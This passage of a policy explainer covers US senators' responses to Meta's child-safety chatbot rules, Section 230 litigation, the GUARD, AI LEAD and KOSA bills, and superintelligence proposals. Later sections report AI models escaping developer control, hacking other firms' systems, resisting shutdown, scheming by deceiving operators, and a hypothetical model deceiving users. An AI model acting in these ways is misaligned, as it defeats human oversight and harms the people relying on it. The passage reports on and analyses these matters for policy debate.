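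### What the courts have decided

The closest ruling about Meta concerns advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, people who lost money on Chinese penny stocks sued over fraudulent Facebook ads, and alleged that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool had used AI to generate some of the text and images. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence at that stage of the case. He wrote that the scammers had supplied the idea, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". The same day, he accepted the defence in a companion case because those plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread ads that scammers wrote.

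A child chatting with a bot contributes far less to the content than a scammer ordering a fraudulent ad, so Seeborg's reasoning should apply more strongly to a chatbot. But it is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations, and other judges need not follow it. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that Seeborg later dismissed the case, in June, because a federal securities law bars that kind of claim. That law would not block a case about a child and a chatbot.

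Two other parts of the March ruling bear on such a case. Meta said software had reviewed the ads, so no person had seen the warning signs. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use software and so could not plead ignorance. He also rejected the claim that Meta had broken its own terms of service, because he read those terms as rules for users and statements of what Meta hoped to do. A family would therefore gain little by arguing that a sexual chat broke Meta's published policies.

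Meta does not appear to have invoked Section 230 for anything a chatbot said. It could have done so when Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued over a Meta chatbot's false statement that he had taken part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, but Starbuck dropped the case. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss his similar lawsuit against Google, relying on ordinary defamation law and leaving the newer questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

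Other AI companies have also avoided the Section 230 defence. OpenAI beat a radio host's defamation claim by arguing that readers could not reasonably have taken ChatGPT's output as fact. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI saw no reason to risk a bad precedent on Section 230 when it could win without it. Nolan's *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (2025) reports that Character.AI did not claim Section 230 protection either. These choices are weak evidence about the law, but they suggest that the companies' own lawyers have doubts about the defence. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring still described the question as unsettled in the courts.

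If Section 230 doesn't protect Meta, the family still has to prove its case under ordinary law. It could claim that Meta was negligent or that the chatbot was a defective product, and it would need to show that the conversations caused a real injury. The leaked standards would help prove that Meta foresaw such conversations, but not that one of them harmed a particular child.

### What different senators would change

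Wyden thinks Section 230 already excludes chatbots from its immunity, so he sees no need for a new statute, though courts would have to agree with him. Hawley would rather write the exclusion into law than wait for the courts. He introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act in 2023 to do so, and has since focused on ensuring that families can sue.

Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, favours repealing Section 230, and a bill from Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, would repeal it two years after enactment. If Wyden is right, repeal would change little about Meta's liability for what its chatbots say. It would matter much more for messages between users, such as those an adult sends a child on Instagram, because Meta could then face claims over them.

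Blackburn and Blumenthal are addressing a different gap. Even without a legal defence, a company that behaves badly may not have broken any law that a court can enforce. KOSA would create a duty of care covering listed harms, including anxiety and depression linked to compulsive use. However, the version its sponsors introduced in 2025 relied on regulators to enforce that duty and gave families no new right to sue.

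### The GUARD Act and the AI LEAD Act

The GUARD Act, which targets chatbots directly, would ban AI companions for minors and require every chatbot to disclose that it is neither human nor a licensed professional. It would also create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves or others. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

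The ban on companions would probably do more than the criminal penalties to prevent what the leaked rules allowed. The permitted remark about a child's "youthful form" is disturbing, but a prosecutor might struggle to show that it is sexually explicit. The ban would cover the relationship itself, whatever words the chatbot used. Its weakness is the definition of a companion, because a general assistant can also be warm, flattering and available all night. Meta would have a strong incentive to argue that its assistant is not a companion.

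Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or a failure to warn. Under this bill the family would argue that Meta had built a product that made sexual advances to children when a reasonable alternative design would not have, and would not need to argue about who "published" the message. The bill does not appear to have had a committee vote.

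### Objections to the bills

To keep minors off a product, a company has to check the ages of adults too. As introduced, the GUARD Act required chatbot companies to verify users' ages with more than a typed birth date. Groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union have long warned that such rules endanger privacy and free speech. People may have to provide an identity document or a face scan before they can ask a private question, and the company or its contractor may then lose the data. Common Dreams' *Senate Panel Advances Kids Online Safety Package Despite Civil Liberties Concerns* (2026) reported the same concern about the bills senators advanced in August. Critics of KOSA add that a vague duty of care would encourage platforms to delete lawful material on subjects such as sexuality or mental health, because deleting it is safer than defending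 it in court.

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a paper for the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues against blanket bans on the grounds that they would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety could leave companies with rules that differ from state to state, and recommends transparency, safeguards against documented harms and better parental controls.

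The privacy objection is serious, and supporters of the GUARD Act can't avoid it by promising light age checks, because Meta's experience with typed birth dates shows how little those achieve. But Ambrose relies on parents, and hardly any parents turn the controls on, according to figures from the former Meta researchers. The AI LEAD Act avoids most of this dispute because it requires no age checks and bans no product. Instead, it makes the developer pay if a court finds the design defective. Its drawback is that compensation comes after the harm.

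### Congress and the August settlement

The House acted first, passing its own package, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117 in June 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package leaves out the duty of care that senators consider essential. Platforms would instead need "reasonable" policies against dangers such as sexual abuse, violence and drug sales. This differs from a duty of care because a company can have reasonable policies and still run a product that makes children anxious or depressed.

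*Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee sent KOSA to the Senate floor on August 5 without recorded opposition. KOSA was one of four bills the committee advanced that day, which together cover addictive design and AI chatbots. Several senators had dismissed the House package as "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

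Three weeks later came Meta's settlement with the states over harm from Facebook and Instagram, which Roll Call's *Kids law needed beyond Meta settlement, backers say* (2026) valued at up to $18 billion, slightly above Law360's later figure. About $5.3 billion of it depends on TikTok, Snap and YouTube limiting teenagers' use and reaching their own settlements. Subject to a federal court's approval, Meta agreed to:

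- check users' ages with a system that outsiders test every year, removing under-13s and restricting under-18s;
- limit teenagers by default to two hours a day across its platforms;
- close most of Facebook and Instagram to them between midnight and 6 a.m., and stop push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.;
- tell supervising parents when a teenager repeatedly searches for terms about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders.

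The age checks resemble what Savage's cancelled study was meant to explore. But none of the terms Roll Call describes covers what a chatbot may say, and a deal with state governments does not normally stop families from bringing their own claims. Blackburn and Blumenthal called the changes "a first step" and asked Congress to pass KOSA by the end of the year, so that the same rules would apply to every social media company.

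That now looks unlikely. As of early December 2026, the full Senate does not appear to have voted on KOSA or the GUARD Act. The best remaining chance for any of the senators' proposals is the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate's version includes a measure by Hawley and Durbin that would let more victims of online child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly promoted or facilitated the abuse, according to *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026). On November 16 the two senators also introduced a bill to stop companies from forcing such cases into private arbitration. Both measures are better suited to cases where an adult messages a child on Instagram than to cases where a chatbot does, since a chatbot's message may involve no human abuser for Meta to have helped.

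Bills that have not become law will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, so Hawley will lose the chair of the subcommittee that has been investigating Meta. Durbin, the senior Democrat on that subcommittee and Hawley's partner on the AI LEAD Act, is retiring.

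## Did senators say Meta should not build superintelligence?

One senator, Vermont independent Bernie Sanders, called in September 2026 for a permanent ban on superintelligence that would apply to every developer, including Meta, because he fears that humans will lose control of it. No senator appears to have argued that Meta's treatment of children makes it unfit to build superintelligence, although several made parts of that argument.

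### What Meta says it is building

In July 2025, two weeks before Reuters reported on the chatbot rules, Zuckerberg published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Field's *Mark Zuckerberg promises you can trust him with superintelligent AI* reported that Zuckerberg imagined people using it especially through wearable glasses. That summer Meta also created Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. IBM's *Meta’s superintelligence lab turns speculation into engineering* described a multibillion-dollar project with a data centre the size of Manhattan and a worldwide search for scientists.

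Meta repeated the aim a year later, in August 2026. Its *The Future is for Everyone* argued that the world should distribute superintelligence widely instead of centralising it, and promised each person a capable agent that "understands you" and "your goals".

Meta's models have not kept pace with this ambition. In early 2026 the company delayed its next language model, which was reportedly worse than its rivals' best models, including one Google had released in November 2025, according to Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. In August, Meta became the third AI company in two weeks, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to admit that a model had gone rogue (TechSpot's *Bernie Sanders tells OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta to pause AI development*, 2026).

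On November 22, 2026, Wang posted an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, he argued that the hardest part of building systems smarter than humans was probably over. His clearest sign of this was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, a model made by Meta's competitor Anthropic. A mathematician at Anthropic had announced the proof two days earlier. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, quotes him as finding it "hard to imagine a world where humanity can maintain control" over AI that improves itself without constraint. He urged the industry to leave its "default path" and said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

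### What senators said in 2025

The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the letters that senators sent Meta on August 15, August 19 and September 8, 2025, or in the transcript of the September 9 hearing. Senators did suspect that Meta was neglecting children in order to keep up with its competitors. In their April letter, Blackburn and Blumenthal had already told Zuckerberg that children's safety should never suffer "for the sake of market competition". The August 19 letter made the same point in a question about time to market and a warning about "the race for AI development". *The Wellbeing Of Children Should Not Be Sacrificed* (2025), from Senator Gallego's office, takes its headline from that warning. The signatories wanted Meta to develop AI more carefully, but did not ask it to stop.

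Klobuchar made the most explicit link at the hearing. She acknowledged that the two witnesses had left before Meta's "current push to catch up in the generative AI space race", but said their testimony raised "serious questions" about whether the company was ignoring child safety in its AI products. Her suspicion was reasonable for chatbots, and she took it no further.

Hawley's judgments were broader. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, he asked both witnesses whether Meta was a force for good. Savage said she didn't see how it could be, and Sattizahn called the company "aggressively ambivalent to people". Hawley concluded that Meta had "profoundly lost its way". A week later, he said chatbot companies "cannot be trusted with this power" and proposed letting victims sue. His office's *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025) quotes his reason,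 that the companies would not change "until they are subject to a jury".

Two other senators drew lessons from the hearing that would apply to advanced AI. Grassley said he had questioned OpenAI and Meta about silencing whistleblowers, and had introduced a bill to protect people who report problems in the AI industry. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, was drafting legislation to let independent researchers study AI platforms, because companies should not "grade their own homework". Both proposals are based on the idea that outsiders can't rely on a developer's own account of its safety, but neither singles out Meta.

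### Sanders and the proposed ban

Sanders came closer than any other senator to connecting the two subjects, in a speech on the Senate floor on February 25, 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Sanders (2026) cited a poll in which 72% of US teenagers said they had used AI for companionship. He asked whether anyone thought 20 years of social media had been good for children, and whether the country should now let "these very same companies" have "even more power over our children's well-being and development".

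Meta is the obvious example of such a company, but Sanders did not name it there. Elsewhere in the speech he listed Zuckerberg among the billionaires driving AI, complained about Meta's data centre in Louisiana, and warned that superintelligent AI could escape human control. He based that warning on what researchers had told him, which was that they did not fully understand how their models make decisions. Sanders raised both concerns in the speech, but he never said that a company that failed children would also fail to control a superintelligence. He proposed a moratorium on all new AI data centres, not only Meta's.

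In an August letter to Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sanders (2026) told them to "Pause AI development" and to "Stop building machines that humans cannot control". He cited the models that had escaped the companies' control and the first use of AI to create new viruses. He did not mention children or use the word "superintelligence". A journalist, Combs (2026), connected the letter to Meta's plans in *Bernie Sanders warns tech entrepreneurs over dangers of unregulated AI*, which set it beside Zuckerberg's latest promotion of superintelligence.

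Sanders accused Meta of breaking its 2025 promise that "we will stop development" if a model reached a critical level of risk that the company could not mitigate. He said AI had now reached a critical threshold, but his evidence was general, such as the CIA director's comparison of AI models to nuclear weapons. He cited no test result for a Meta model, so he could not show that Meta had broken the promise. Because the promise depends on Meta's own assessment, the company could also say indefinitely that no model had reached that level of risk.

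Then came the ban. On September 3, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. According to Senator Sanders's office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would:

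- forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow a government, or has dangerous abilities such as resisting shutdown;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models;
- punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

The announcement mentions Meta and superintelligence together, which none of the 2025 letters did. It lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose AI had hacked into other firms' systems, and says none of the three had acted on its earlier promises. It doesn't mention the chatbot rules or the suppressed research.

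Wang's November essay gave supporters of regulation a new argument, and Faisal reported that lawmakers were quoting it within hours. In Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026), one congresswoman asked how many more AI engineers and scientists "need to warn us about the catastrophic consequences of inaction". She was citing Meta's AI chief in support of regulation, which is almost the opposite of calling Meta unfit.

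### The Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill

Hawley had put his own concern about superintelligence into a bill a year before Sanders. On September 29, 2025, less than two weeks after saying that AI companies could not be trusted, he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their statements in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Hawley's office, do not mention Meta. Blumenthal said that "AI companies have rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public".

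The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a hundred trillion trillion. Sanders told the Senate five months later that training the most advanced models would soon take ten times that many, so the threshold would probably cover every leading developer. Each would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over, on request, its code, training data and model weights (the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves). A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

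Government testers would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Under the bill, these include loss of control, use as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which an AI deceives the people who run it. Testers would try to break a system's safeguards at least as hard as a sophisticated attacker would, and would give the developer a formal report.

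The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or could easily be modified to have, all three of these characteristics: it can work on its own for long periods towards broad goals, it matches or exceeds humans in most mental tasks, and it might be able to alter itself in ways that escape human control. The department would have to help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent. If that looked likely, the department would draw up options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

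The bill is a serious proposal, but it would not have stopped Meta or anyone else from building superintelligence. Developers would have to take part in the evaluation and supply information, but their systems would not have to pass, so a company could get an alarming report and release the system anyway. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a favourable analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the disclosure rules apply before release but not before training or use inside the company, when a superintelligence might already be dangerous. The White House, by contrast, was warning that AI regulation could slow innovation and help China, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*.

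The bill also would not have covered the chatbot scandal. It defines a system as out of control when, for example, the system breaks its designers' rules or pursues goals they did not intend. A chatbot that flirted with a child because Meta's rules allowed it was doing what Meta considered acceptable. The bill also has no provision on whether a developer has suppressed research or misled Congress. The Sanders-Casar proposal, as its sponsors describe it, likewise applies based on what an AI system can do, regardless of the history of the company that made it. Under either bill, Meta's record with children would not affect whether it could legally build superintelligence.

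### Is the record evidence about superintelligence?

It is at least evidence about the product Meta has described. A personal agent that knows a teenager's goals raises many of the same problems as a chatbot that plays a girlfriend, and Zuckerberg would be in charge of both. The letter from Senator Schatz's office quoted Zuckerberg's April 2025 suggestion that people could have an AI friend that "understands them in the way their feed algorithms do".

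Sattizahn had worked on Facebook's ranking algorithms, which decide what people see. He told Blackburn that he had tried to make them safer by examining their coefficients, the numbers that set how much each signal counts, but the engineers said they didn't look at those numbers. If the algorithm's predictions worked and engagement rose, they assumed the result "must be good". He said ranking uses more structured data than a chatbot and is easier to control, so if Meta could not manage ranking, he had "no idea" how it would manage AI.

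The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because no AI company can predict everything a large model will do from its weights, so developers have to test its behaviour instead. Sattizahn's complaint about what Meta measured is harder to dismiss. He said bonuses depended on engagement and that managers told him to justify safety work by its effect on engagement. A company that judged a powerful model by engagement could easily miss that it was deceiving people, since users may still enjoy talking to it.

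The suppressed research is more worrying still, because AI developers do much of their own safety testing and decide how much of it to publish. Sattizahn told the hearing that Meta's lawyers had said dozens of times that they did not want certain data because an outside audit would show that Meta knew about the harm. The same reasoning would apply to a test in which a model tried to avoid being shut down. Nobody has shown that Meta has hidden such a result, but Sattizahn's testimony is a good reason not to take the company's word that none exists.

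The inference also has limits. Staff wrote the chatbot rules, and Meta could correct them by deleting a few passages. A superintelligence that escaped would be doing something nobody had approved, and preventing that is a technical problem that good intentions don't solve. The escapes of 2026 partly support this, since one happened at Anthropic, which was not among the five companies in Hawley's child-safety inquiry. Three companies are far too few to establish a pattern, but a company can evidently have a clean record with children and still lose control of a model.

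The witnesses' knowledge is also out of date. Both left Meta before the superintelligence lab existed, and Wang came from outside the company, so neither witness can say how the lab tests its models.

Meta has also changed, most visibly by pausing teenagers' access to its AI characters and agreeing to new limits in its settlement with the states. Its lawyer Paul Schmidt told a California court in August 2026 that children's mental health is something "Meta takes seriously and tries to act on". For *Meta defends its child safety efforts*, Grantham-Philips (2026) also interviewed Marc Berkman, who runs the Organization for Social Media Safety. He said Meta had introduced its safeguards because of public pressure, not out of concern.

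Sattizahn had told Coons much the same, that Meta did the right thing only when it feared losing control of its money or facing outside regulation. The timing of the chatbot changes fits his account, since Meta removed the offending passages after a reporter asked about them. If he is right, the reforms are real but are weak evidence of how Meta behaves without outside scrutiny. Outside pressure also works best when people can see a harm and the company can still fix it, and an AI system that humans could no longer control might meet neither condition.

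Meta is meanwhile trying to reduce that pressure. In a critique of Zuckerberg's August essay, Platformer cited the New York Times in noting that Meta has created four political action committees to fight state regulation of AI and planned to spend $65 million in 2026. It also contrasted his promise of "community compacts" near data centres with the start of the Louisiana project, which involved dozens of non-disclosure agreements and no public meeting before state officials announced the deal.

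### Is Meta worse than its rivals?

Any case for barring Meta in particular needs evidence that it is worse than other developers. At the hearing, Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, asked Sattizahn whether what he had described was unusual or normal in the industry. Sattizahn called it "pure Meta". He said every technology company makes compromises when it is in a hurry, but he had not heard of another that deferred so blindly to its lawyers.

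He based this on his own experience at Sony PlayStation and that of colleagues who had worked at Google and elsewhere. This gives him some basis for comparing Meta with other technology companies, but little for ranking it against OpenAI or Anthropic. His claim is also narrower than the phrase suggests, because it concerns lawyers' power over research, not how much harm each company does.

Nine days after Sattizahn testified, Hawley asked Meta and four other companies whether anyone had suppressed studies of how chatbots affect children, so he evidently thought the problem might extend beyond Meta. Opening an investigation proves nothing about the other four, and Sattizahn could still be right that Meta's lawyers were unusually powerful. The companies' answers would test his claim far better than his own work experience can, but Hawley has not published them.
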